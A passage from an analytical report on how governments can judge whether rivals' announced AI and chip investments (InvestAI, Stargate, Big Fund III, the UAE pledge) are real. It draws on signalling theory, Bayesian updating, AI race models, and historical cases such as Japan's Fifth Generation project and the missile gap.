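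Some of the capacity Stargate lost stayed in the United States. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900-megawatt site. A rival should deduct that capacity from its estimate for OpenAI but keep it in its estimate for the United States, and expect it under Microsoft's name.

### InvestAI and the AI gigafactories

InvestAI is mostly private money that the European Union hopes to attract. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the €200 billion initiative in Paris in February 2025. About €150 billion of it was a pledge that investors and companies had announced the day before as the EU AI Champions Initiative, so adding the two announcements to get €350 billion counts that pledge twice. The investors had earmarked their money for AI opportunities in Europe over five years, so they could still decide not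 to spend it if they found nothing worth investing in.

The public part was €50 billion, and little of it was clearly new. The Commission said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes with a digital component, including Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe. Member states could add money from their regional development funds. Redirected money can still help AI companies, but a rival should not add it to what those programmes had already announced.

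The most concrete part is a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission suggested that the EU budget take on some of the other investors' risk, as some sponsors of Chinese guidance funds do, so the headline figure does not show the eventual public cost.

By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The applicants planned to buy at least three million chips, enough for about 30 gigafactories, while the Commission wanted four or five. This shows wide interest, but applying was easy and not binding. It is unclear how much money, if any, the gigafactories have received since. The EU's smaller "AI factories", built around public supercomputers, belong to a separate programme that started earlier, so their machines are not evidence that InvestAI has paid out.

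Europe's chip programme has a similar make-up and a longer record. The European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the Commission was responsible for only €4.5 billion, or 5 percent, of the €86 billion expected under the European Chips Act by 2030. Member states and industry were to supply the rest. Germany had promised Intel €9.9 billion for a factory in Magdeburg, the largest project of the period, but Intel cancelled it in July 2025. The German government kept its money, so this failure, like that of Wuhan's HSMC, cost taxpayers far less than the amount announced.

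### The Emirates' $1.4 trillion

In March 2025 the White House announced that the United Arab Emirates had committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework in the United States, covering AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. The UAE's sovereign funds hold very large assets abroad, so the pledge isn't impossible, but to meet it they would have to move much of their wealth into the United States or borrow heavily.

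The known deals are far smaller. That month the Abu Dhabi state fund ADQ and an American energy investor set up a partnership to invest more than $25 billion in power projects, largely for data centres. The partners expected to contribute $5 billion at the start. Even if ADQ provided all of it, that would be less than half a percent of $1.4 trillion. Other deals certainly exist, but there seems to be no public account that totals what Emirati investors have contracted or paid under the framework, or that separates AI from other investments, such as aluminium.

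Money from the Gulf is also easy to count more than once. If MGX buys a share of an American data centre, the purchase could appear in the Emirates' $1.4 trillion pledge, in Stargate's $500 billion and in a company's own investment plan. A rival adding up pledges to America could then count the same dollar three times. When OpenAI announced Stargate, it did not say how much MGX would contribute.

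### The programmes by stage

The table gives the latest total found for each stage, in billions of US dollars unless marked otherwise. An empty cell means no reliable figure exists, not that the amount is zero.

| Programme | Announced | Appropriated or registered | Awarded or contracted | Paid or spent | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, factories | 39 | 39 | 31.7 | 13.1 | |
| CHIPS Act, research | 11 | 11 | about 2.2 in new awards | 0.5 | |
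| Stargate | 500 | | over 10 GW "secured" | 23 to 31, Abilene only | at least 618 MW |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | | | | |
| Emirati framework | 1,400 | | | | |
| Big Fund III | 47.5 | 47.5 | | | |

The Emirati framework, the largest announcement in the table, has an entry only in the first column, as does InvestAI. A programme's size does not indicate how far it has progressed. The smallest sums have the best records, partly because a legislature had to vote for them.

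Big Fund III's $47.5 billion is what its shareholders have promised to pay over as long as ten years, while the CHIPS Act's $39 billion is money that Congress has already provided. The Chinese figure is about a fifth larger, but neither figure measures spending, so the difference doesn't show that China is spending more. The Commerce Department had paid out an average of about $3.6 billion a year by April 2026. Big Fund III would receive about $4.7 billion a year if its shareholders paid evenly over ten years, but outsiders can't confirm that they do.

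Big Fund III buys shares, which it can later sell, while most CHIPS awards are still grants. A company gains more from a $100 million grant than from selling $100 million of shares at a fair price. Both totals also leave out other support, such as the American tax credit and money from Chinese local governments. An analyst who wants one comparison should estimate what companies received from all sources in the same year, and accept a wide range for China.

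### What outsiders can follow

American records are much better than Chinese ones on who received public money and when. GAO could name the companies, count their milestones and report that five payments were smaller than planned, by an average of $15.4 million. Chinese analysts can read this for free, while American analysts studying Big Fund III have no public total for payments.

The American advantage is shrinking in places. GAO withheld the terms of several equity deals because they were proprietary, and Intel no longer has to report on its old milestones. Auditors also found gaps in Commerce's fraud controls, including that it had not considered audits to recover overpayments, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*. These gaps are bad for the programme, but auditors were able to look for them and publish what they found, which is good evidence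 that its records can be checked. China's National Audit Office has done the same for guidance funds, though for far fewer of them.

Outsiders can follow the EU's own budget closely, and the Court of Auditors checks it. The money is harder to follow when a programme such as InvestAI combines that budget with contributions from 27 governments and private investors. The €150 billion from companies has no budget line.

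Private pledges are opaque in every country. Outsiders know how much of Stargate is operating because Epoch AI studied satellite images and permits, and because Oracle is a listed company that answers investors' questions. Much the same methods work for Alibaba or a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but they reveal little about an unlisted company or a sovereign fund, whether in Abu Dhabi, Beijing or San Francisco.

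## Signalling theory and experiments: what an announcement tells a rival

A rival government often has to choose its response before anyone can trace the money. Game theorists have studied how much can be learned from a statement by someone who might gain by exaggerating. That depends mainly on what the person gives up by making the statement and on how far the two sides want the same outcome.

### Cheap talk

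Cheap talk is a claim that can be made without expense or penalty, whether or not it is true, but it can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows something that matters to a receiver, such as how much money a programme will really get. The sender issues a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If the sender wants the receiver to believe a somewhat higher figure than the true one, an exact figure can't be credible, because the sender would always inflate it and the receiver would learn to discount it. The sender can credibly reveal only a rough range that contains the true figure.

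Crawford and Sobel also found that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* shows that the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but that the receiver can do no better than ignore the message if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Governments competing in AI fall between these extremes, since each wants to win but neither gains from a race that began with a misunderstanding.

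The trillion-yuan target of China's national venture capital guidance fund makes sense as a rough indication of size. It places the fund among Beijing's largest programmes, but a foreign reader shouldn't expect to learn from it whether 300 billion or 900 billion yuan will arrive.

Some public investment figures are harder to fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to disclosures that a sender can withhold but not falsify. Stock exchange filings are close to the latter, because a listed company that invents an investment risks punishment. It may still be able to keep a real investment quiet for a while, as China Construction Bank did with its stake in Big Fund III.

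### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a government without the stated intention or means would find too expensive to imitate. The economist Michael Spence formalised the idea in 1973, with education as the example. In his model, a degree doesn't make a worker more productive, but more productive workers can earn one at lower cost, so employers can treat it as evidence of productivity.

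A rival can trust a signal only if sending it would cost an unfunded programme more than the programme would gain by being believed. Suppose a signal costs a funded programme 2 units and an unfunded one 10. If being believed is worth 5 units, only the funded programme sends the signal. If it is worth 12, both send it, and the rival cannot tell which is funded.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applied this reasoning to states. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops. They can also tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will face only if they break their word, such as voters' anger.

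Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these costs differ in when the sender pays and in whether the final cost depends on what the sender does later. The other two combinations give two more kinds of cost. The sender pays installment costs in the future whatever it does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. It pays reducible costs now, but recovers some of them by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately, but a war would then cost it less, so its threat to fight becomes more believable.

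Most real acts combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising troops sinks costs and also ties a leader's hands by improving the chance of winning a war. In the model, a leader sometimes bluffs even with a costly signal, which doesn't happen in models with only one kind of cost. Expensive acts are therefore strong evidence of intentions, but not proof.

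### Sorting the acts in an AI programme

The table sorts the main acts in an AI programme by what they would cost a government that didn't intend to finish the programme or couldn't afford to.

| Act | Cost without following through | Main kind of cost | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing a target | Some embarrassment, often for a successor | Almost none | Priorities |
| Registering a commitment | A duty to pay by a deadline | Tied hands | Who owes money, and how much at most |
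| Paying in capital | Cash the investor can't use until the fund returns it | Partly sunk | Money available to invest |
| Ordering chips | A deposit, a cancellation fee or a loss on resale | Sunk and reducible | Equipment that may arrive |
| Running a data centre | Buildings, chips, power and staff | Sunk and installment | Capacity that exists now |

This order is only a rough guide, because the same act costs some governments much more than others. When China's finance ministry pays 10 billion yuan into a national fund, the money moves between state accounts, and the ministry can expect to get back what the fund doesn't invest. A poor province like Guizhou would have to borrow or cut other spending to make the same payment, so the payment would be a stronger signal of commitment from Guizhou than from the central government.

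Registered commitments tie investors' hands only if somebody enforces them. All 19 investors in Big Fund III are state-owned, so the state both makes the commitment and enforces it, and may choose to be lenient about deadlines. A private investor that missed a payment would face a greater risk of enforcement.

A chip order carries a reducible cost if the deposit counts towards the price. A buyer that has paid a fifth in advance needs to pay only the remaining four-fifths to get the chips, so it has more reason to complete the purchase than before. The same is true of a half-built data centre that already has a substation. Money spent on a launch ceremony doesn't make the rest of the project cheaper.

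A working data centre is a capability as well as a signal, so a rival has to take it seriously whatever its owner intended. But construction can mislead rivals about demand when the builder doesn't bear the cost. A developer that builds mainly to obtain land or cheap power, as some in China did, can profit from a building that nobody needs. An analyst should ask who would lose money if the project failed, and whether that party made the promise.

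Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied costly signalling to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. They recommend that policymakers make pledges or commit to actions that would be costly to abandon. One of their examples, which they classify as an installment cost, is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a similar one. They also warn that such signals can conflict with privacy and security, since proving a claim may mean revealing more than a government wants to.

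A company's signal isn't necessarily its government's. CSET's summary of the report notes that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may have different motives from their home states. Foreign readers don't always make this distinction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst in Beijing could make the same mistake with Stargate, because a president announced it.

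Costly signals are much better at showing that a government intends to build AI than at showing how the government will use it. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money now wouldn't help much, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from calming its rivals, so it would spend the money too. A government's intentions can also change with its leaders. Its investment plans can change in the same way, as the cancelled Natcast agreements showed.

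### One announcement, several audiences

Chinese officials who set investment targets usually care more about readers at home than about foreign governments. A mayor may aim an announcement at the superiors who decide on promotions. When Beijing sets the target, local officials learn which projects it will favour, state banks learn which loans they can defend if borrowers default, and private investors learn where orders and subsidies are likely to go.

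Beijing's interests are closer to those of its own officials and banks than to Washington's, so domestic readers can learn more from the same announcement. This also helps foreign readers. If Beijing declared AI a priority only to impress Washington, it would send its own banks and provinces into the wrong industry. Exaggerating the sum would do much less damage, because a provincial official will probably do much the same whether the announced figure is one trillion yuan or 600 billion. A foreign analyst can therefore trust the choice of industry more than the amount.

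Messages for domestic readers can also look contradictory from abroad. Beijing has promoted AI data centres, while Study Times has warned against rushing to build them. Both messages were probably meant for local officials, who were supposed to build data centres but not in every county. Imbrie and colleagues warn that officials may misread signals when they lack the context to assess a technology, and they recommend that competitors hold dialogues and crisis exercises to clarify assumptions.

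A government may also keep quiet about a programme because rivals would hear the announcement. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem for an AI laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning helps defenders protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. It also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead the competitor to speed up. In the model, advanced laboratories lose more when a competitor speeds up, so they publish fewer of their findings.

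In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced. Only 18 percent of the advanced ones publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. As a result, 60 percent of published warnings come from advanced laboratories. A competitor that sees a warning fully believes the danger is real but lowers its estimate of how advanced the sender is.

Investment targets differ from these warnings because governments can invent them. But a state with a strong programme may have a similar reason to stay silent if publicity would bring export controls, while officials running a weak local programme have good reason to seek attention. Announced programmes would then be weaker on average than unannounced ones. A rival that discounts announced programmes for this reason should also raise its estimate of unannounced ones.

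### Updating an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that new evidence justifies:

P(funded | evidence) = P(evidence | funded) × P(funded) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival is assessing 100 possible programmes, 40 of which will receive serious funding. Governments announce 36 of the funded programmes (90 percent) and 36 of the 60 unfunded ones (60 percent). Half of the announced programmes are therefore funded, so an announcement raises the probability that a programme is funded from 40 to 50 percent.

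Now suppose that large paid-in capital appears in 80 percent of funded programmes and 10 percent of unfunded ones. Out of 100 programmes, 40 of them funded, that is 32 funded programmes and 6 unfunded ones. This evidence alone therefore raises the probability that a programme is funded from 40 percent to 32 out of 38, or about 84 percent. Paid-in capital is more informative than an announcement because it is eight times as common among funded programmes as among unfunded ones, whereas announcements are only one and a half times as common.

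| What the rival knows | Probability of funding |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% |
| An announcement | 50% |
| Large paid-in capital | 84% |
| Both | 89% |
| An announcement, with no paid-in capital visible, if all payments are public | 18% |
| The same, if only half of payments are public | 39% |

The rows that combine two pieces of evidence assume that announcing a programme doesn't itself make payment more or less likely. That may be wrong, because a leader who has announced a fund might push investors harder to pay.

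The last two rows matter for interpreting China's announcements. If every payment were public, finding none would be strong evidence against the programme. If half of the payments are secret, finding none lowers the probability only from 50 to 39 percent. Big Fund III publishes no total for paid-in capital, which is weak evidence that its investors haven't paid.

Repeated headlines can also distort the estimate. An analyst who treated three reports of the same fund, such as China's national AI fund, as three independent announcements would raise the probability from 40 to 69 percent. The correct figure is still 50 percent, because the second and third reports contain nothing new.

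The least certain input is the share of never-funded programmes that governments announce anyway. If it were 30 percent instead of 60, an announcement would raise the probability to 67 percent. If it were 90 percent, an announcement would not change the probability. Analysts could estimate this share from older programmes, but they would need a list of those that governments considered and never announced. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as funded, for example investors paying in half of the target within five years. Otherwise a fund that received 30 percent of its target, as the China Internet Investment Fund did, could count as a success or a failure depending on what the analyst expected.

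### When to react

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the programme is funded, *R* the cost of reacting needlessly, and *F* the cost of failing to react to a real programme. Reacting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*, because it is a mistake only if the programme is unfunded. Not reacting has an expected cost of *p* × *F*. A government should therefore react when

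*p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *F*)

Two rivals may both put the probability at 50 percent and still be right to act differently. Suppose one has chipmakers that compete directly with Chinese ones, and would lose 40 units by failing to react and 10 by reacting needlessly. It should act if the probability is above 20 percent. The other has few such companies and would have to pay for an expensive new subsidy programme. If it would lose 10 units by failing to react and 40 by reacting needlessly, it should wait until the probability passes 80 percent. Evidence of large paid-in capital would raise the estimate to 89 percent, and then both should act.

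The same government should also require different levels of evidence for different responses. Assigning three more analysts to a fund wastes little money if the fund turns out to be empty, so even a small chance that the fund is real can justify it. Matching the fund's headline sum with public money requires much stronger evidence.

Often the best response is to wait for better evidence. Suppose either mistake causes a loss of 10 units and there is a 50 percent chance that the investment is real. Acting and not acting each have an expected loss of 5. If the government could first see whether large paid-in capital appeared, it would wrongly react 5 percent of the time and wrongly hold back 10 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 1.5. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay causes a loss of less than 3.5 units. The loss from delay will usually be below that for a fund that pays out over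 ten years, but perhaps not for a chip order that would use up a factory's entire output.

The competitor in Ding's model follows the same rule. In the numerical example, speeding up lowers its payoff by 6 units, including the extra risk of an accident, and adds 10 if the other laboratory is advanced. It therefore loses 6 units by reacting needlessly and 4 by missing an opportunity, so the threshold for speeding up is a 60 percent chance that the other laboratory is advanced. The competitor's estimate after a warning is also 60 percent, so it is indifferent between speeding up and not, and in equilibrium it speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

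If a subsidy then encourages more laboratories to publish, the competitor's estimate rises only from 60 to 61 percent, but the competitor now speeds up after every warning. A government that monitored only its rival's beliefs would miss this change. Ding shows that the response is more gradual when competitors have different costs and thresholds, as real ones do.

### Experiments with costly signals

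The theory assumes that receivers notice costs and draw the right conclusions. To test whether they notice costs, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. Each read about Country X, which threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly varied the kind of cost X incurred and its size, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

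| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high. Quek suggests that a low-cost signal may reveal that the sender isn't willing to bear a higher cost. However, even a low reducible cost raised the rating by almost a full point. Ratings for high installment costs did not differ significantly from those for no cost, perhaps because people discount future payments.

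If governments reason in the same way, a token first payment into a large fund will not impress rivals, but a modest deposit that makes a data centre cheaper to finish might. The installment result is also consistent with giving little weight to a ten-year payment schedule.

But the experiment has limits. The four versions with no cost described essentially the same threat, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap must come mostly from the wording, and it is larger than the 0.85 points that high sunk costs added, so the changes within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Respondents also knew exactly what X had paid, which outsiders rarely know about a Chinese fund. And they were judging a threat of war between imaginary countries, not an investment plan from a government they had opinions about.

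Ordinary Americans aren't intelligence analysts either, though Quek cites a study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the public did. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that either group judged correctly, because these surveys measure whether people believe a signal, not whether they should.

A 2016 experiment by Quek came closer to testing that. Participants played a signalling game with real incentives, and those randomly assigned strong resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost. The signal was therefore informative, but receivers were equally likely to back down with or without it. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51 percent of recipients online and 56 percent in a laboratory at MIT.

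People may therefore give cheap statements too much weight and costly ones too little. If officials make the same mistake, they will overreact to a headline target and underreact when the money arrives. An easy safeguard is to write down in advance how much each kind of evidence should change the estimate, as in the Bayesian example.

### Does a more accurate reading make a race safer?

A better estimate of a rival's AI investment helps a government avoid expensive mistakes, but it doesn't always make the world safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI and finds that information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster.

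In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to its caution, so a winner with a caution of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of hostility, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

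If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. At full hostility, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a caution of 0.3, while one that is a full point ahead can be completely careful. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Hostility | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
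|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. If teams also know each other's capability, a strong leader takes risks too when its rival is close behind, which makes openness more dangerous than private knowledge in the first two rows. Openness is safer in the last row, where hostility is lower and cutting corners matters more relative to skill.

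The model assumes that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and lets luck affect who wins. In its model of two states, a setting called decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50.

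Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, the threshold is about 6. Below it, the benefit of developers relaxing when they discover a large gap outweighs the danger of them cutting corners when they discover a small one. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress. AI would fit that description if adding chips to a known method reliably produced better models, but less well if progress depended on unpredictable new ideas.

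In both models, a state's capability is fixed before the race begins, and the state chooses only how careful to be. But governments mostly respond to a rival's announced fund by changing their own spending, so the models don't directly predict what happens when an analyst cuts an estimate of China's investment in half. The models also compare complete knowledge with complete ignorance, whereas an analyst has a wide range of estimates and may be confidently wrong.

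*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. So if a rival's money is real, the rival will probably move faster, but it won't necessarily be more reckless.

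Learning that one side is far behind has mixed effects too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a leader will wait and make its system safer if reliable monitoring shows that its rival can't deploy AGI for a long time. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to use a risky technology, a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard holds back until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work which found that a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high and reduces it when hostility is low.

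An experiment also suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a company could make a safe choice, which moved it forward one step, or an unsafe choice, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the winner's chance of losing all its earnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

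The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. The rival's last move mattered more. When the two were level and the participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of making an unsafe move in the next round were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

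These patterns came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered tests, and they don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. Participants could also see their rival's true position and last move, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a player misreads a rival. It does suggest that a government that wrongly believes a rival is racing may start racing itself and so lead the rival to race too.

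Correcting an inflated estimate of Chinese spending should therefore reduce the danger in the most common case, where the United States believes China is close behind and learns that it is further back. The correction could increase the danger if the analyst also finds unannounced support that closes the gap, or if Beijing learns how large the American lead is and decides it must take more risks to catch up.

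Governments can limit some of these effects by choosing who gets the information. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about an AI race, warns that people who have only public information are likely to misjudge the situation, and suggests requiring transparency at least towards government officials. In Ding's model, when laboratories can report a danger to defenders in confidence as well as in public, the competitor speeds up after 8 percent of public warnings instead of 61 percent.

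Rival states find it harder to create such a channel. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify restraint in AI, cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten security. Foreign inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre could settle whether the announced investment was real, but they would also learn where the chips were and how to disable them.

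## How governments have responded to rivals' announced programmes

In the 1980s the United States, Britain and the European Community set up computing programmes after Japan announced one. The American programme alone cost about $1 billion, more than twice what Japan ended up spending. For past cases like this one, historians can now compare what officials believed when they made their decisions with what the rival actually had.

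### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982. Its engineers hoped to build machines that used many processors at once to reason from large stores of facts. They aimed for at least 100 million logical inferences a second, about 1,000 times what an ordinary workstation could then manage.

Histories of AI usually put the planned budget of Japan's Fifth Generation project at $850 million, which may include money that MITI hoped to get from companies. Some later accounts put it in the billions. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the actual investment as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.5 million. The IPSJ Computer Museum, an online museum of Japanese computing, gives nearly the same yen figure, spread over 11 years. Ishikawa's dollar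 figure assumes 130 yen to the dollar, but a dollar bought about 250 yen when the project began. At that rate, Japan spent about $217 million, roughly a quarter of the $850 million.

The engineers did build working machines, the largest with 512 processors. According to Tech Monitor, MITI's plan for the last stage had called for 1,000 processing nodes and a computer that could interpret human speech. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they overtook the specialised machines, and the project failed commercially. Foreign observers had therefore overestimated the method as well as the money, and full funding would probably not have saved the project.

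The American response, the Strategic Computing Initiative, ran from 1983 to 1993. Britain's Alvey Programme followed in 1984, with a budget of about £350 million from government and industry, and the European Community started a research programme called ESPRIT.

Some of these responses were useful. The American programme never produced the promised broad machine intelligence, but it funded early research on self-driving vehicles. Sweden set up a computer science institute in 1985, partly in response to Japan, and it still exists. Computing research was worth funding whatever Japan did, so a government could overestimate the threat and still spend the money well. Copying Japan's choice of technology was riskier, because that choice turned out to be wrong.

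### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach American cities. The Soviets tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

This was only talk, but American analysts believed it. A CIA paper of June 1959 accepted mass production of missiles as a fact, according to Parkinson and Potter's history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that Khrushchev told his son the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

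| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs or launchers in mid-1961 | Number |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | about 200 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 |
| Official estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the later count. The Air Force's 1960 figure was about 50 times too high, and even the Army and Navy figures were off by a factor of 12.

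Part of the error came from comparing different kinds of numbers. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians compared these with the number the United States planned to build. Readers make the same mistake today when they compare a Chinese fund's target with American spending.

The military services also had money at stake. Bird and Bird point out that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a large threat. It stood to receive more bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with it for funds. Its analysts had very little evidence, though, and could sincerely have assumed the worst.

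Better evidence took years to arrive. U-2 spy planes photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, so failing to find missiles in the photographs proved little, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months during the controversy. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights. Analysts learned to recognise launch sites by studying the Soviet test ranges, which had a similar layout. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in 1961 that senior generals considered Khrushchev's claims a bluff.

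By September the analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. Their *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian at the State Department, also put the number of shorter-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them aimed at Europe. The Soviets wanted more shorter-range launchers than American analysts had supposed. Khrushchev had lied about his ICBMs, but it would have been a dangerous mistake to dismiss the whole Soviet missile programme as a bluff.

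John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, although the CIA had briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. Within months of taking office he won two additional appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15 percent, according to the publisher's summary of Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*. Kennedy defended such spending by saying that, if the country had to err, "I want us to err on the side of security" (quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*). This reasoning is sound when a needless reaction does little harm compared with a missed threat. But new missiles were expensive, and they gave the Soviets a reason to build more of their own.

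### The claim that China would spend $70 billion

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, told an audience that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017. She expected it to spend at least $70 billion by 2020, which would require growth of 80 percent a year. "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending," she said (Pawlyk, 2018, *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*). Pawlyk put Pentagon spending on AI at hundreds of millions of dollars, but also cited a research firm's figures that implied about $2.4 billion.

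Jamieson did not explain how the Air Force had arrived at the $70 billion. She also did not say that it was government money or that it was for research, but others added those details. In July 2019 an opinion article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. The article was therefore comparing a forecast for a whole country with one department's research budget. MIT Technology Review described the number as circulating in Washington and feeding fears that the United States was losing an AI arms race.

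In December 2019, CSET researchers Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to measure the Chinese government's spending on AI research and development in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They started from the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which do not list AI separately, so they estimated AI's share from the projects funded by two large research programmes. In one programme, 22 of 594 projects clearly involved AI, and 85 did under a looser definition that included robots and "smart" systems. For military research they had to guess, using spending that the ministry had left unexplained.

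| Kind of research, 2018 | Total, billion yuan | Assumed AI share | AI research, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | about 13.5–57.5 |

The estimated total for China is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. The United States planned to spend about $5 billion on AI in fiscal 2020, so the two governments were probably spending similar amounts. Acharya and Arnold had little confidence in their exact figures but were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year. China's entire reported public research budget was about $63 billion, and AI was one of many priorities.

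Acharya and Arnold also estimated how much guidance funds were investing in AI, using a calculation like the formula at the start of this report. They found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with targets totalling $628 billion. If the funds had raised a third of that, they held $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of it each year, they put about $40 billion into companies in 2018, and if 5 to 20 percent of that went to AI, they invested $2 billion to $8 billion in AI that year. Acharya and Arnold considered even this range generous. Treating the targets as the year's AI investment would therefore overstate it by a factor of at least 78.

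Their paper mainly refutes the people who misquoted Jamieson, although people often treat it as a refutation of Jamieson herself. She had said "total spending", which could include everything Chinese companies and police forces paid for AI products. Nobody outside the Air Force can test her figure without knowing what it covered.

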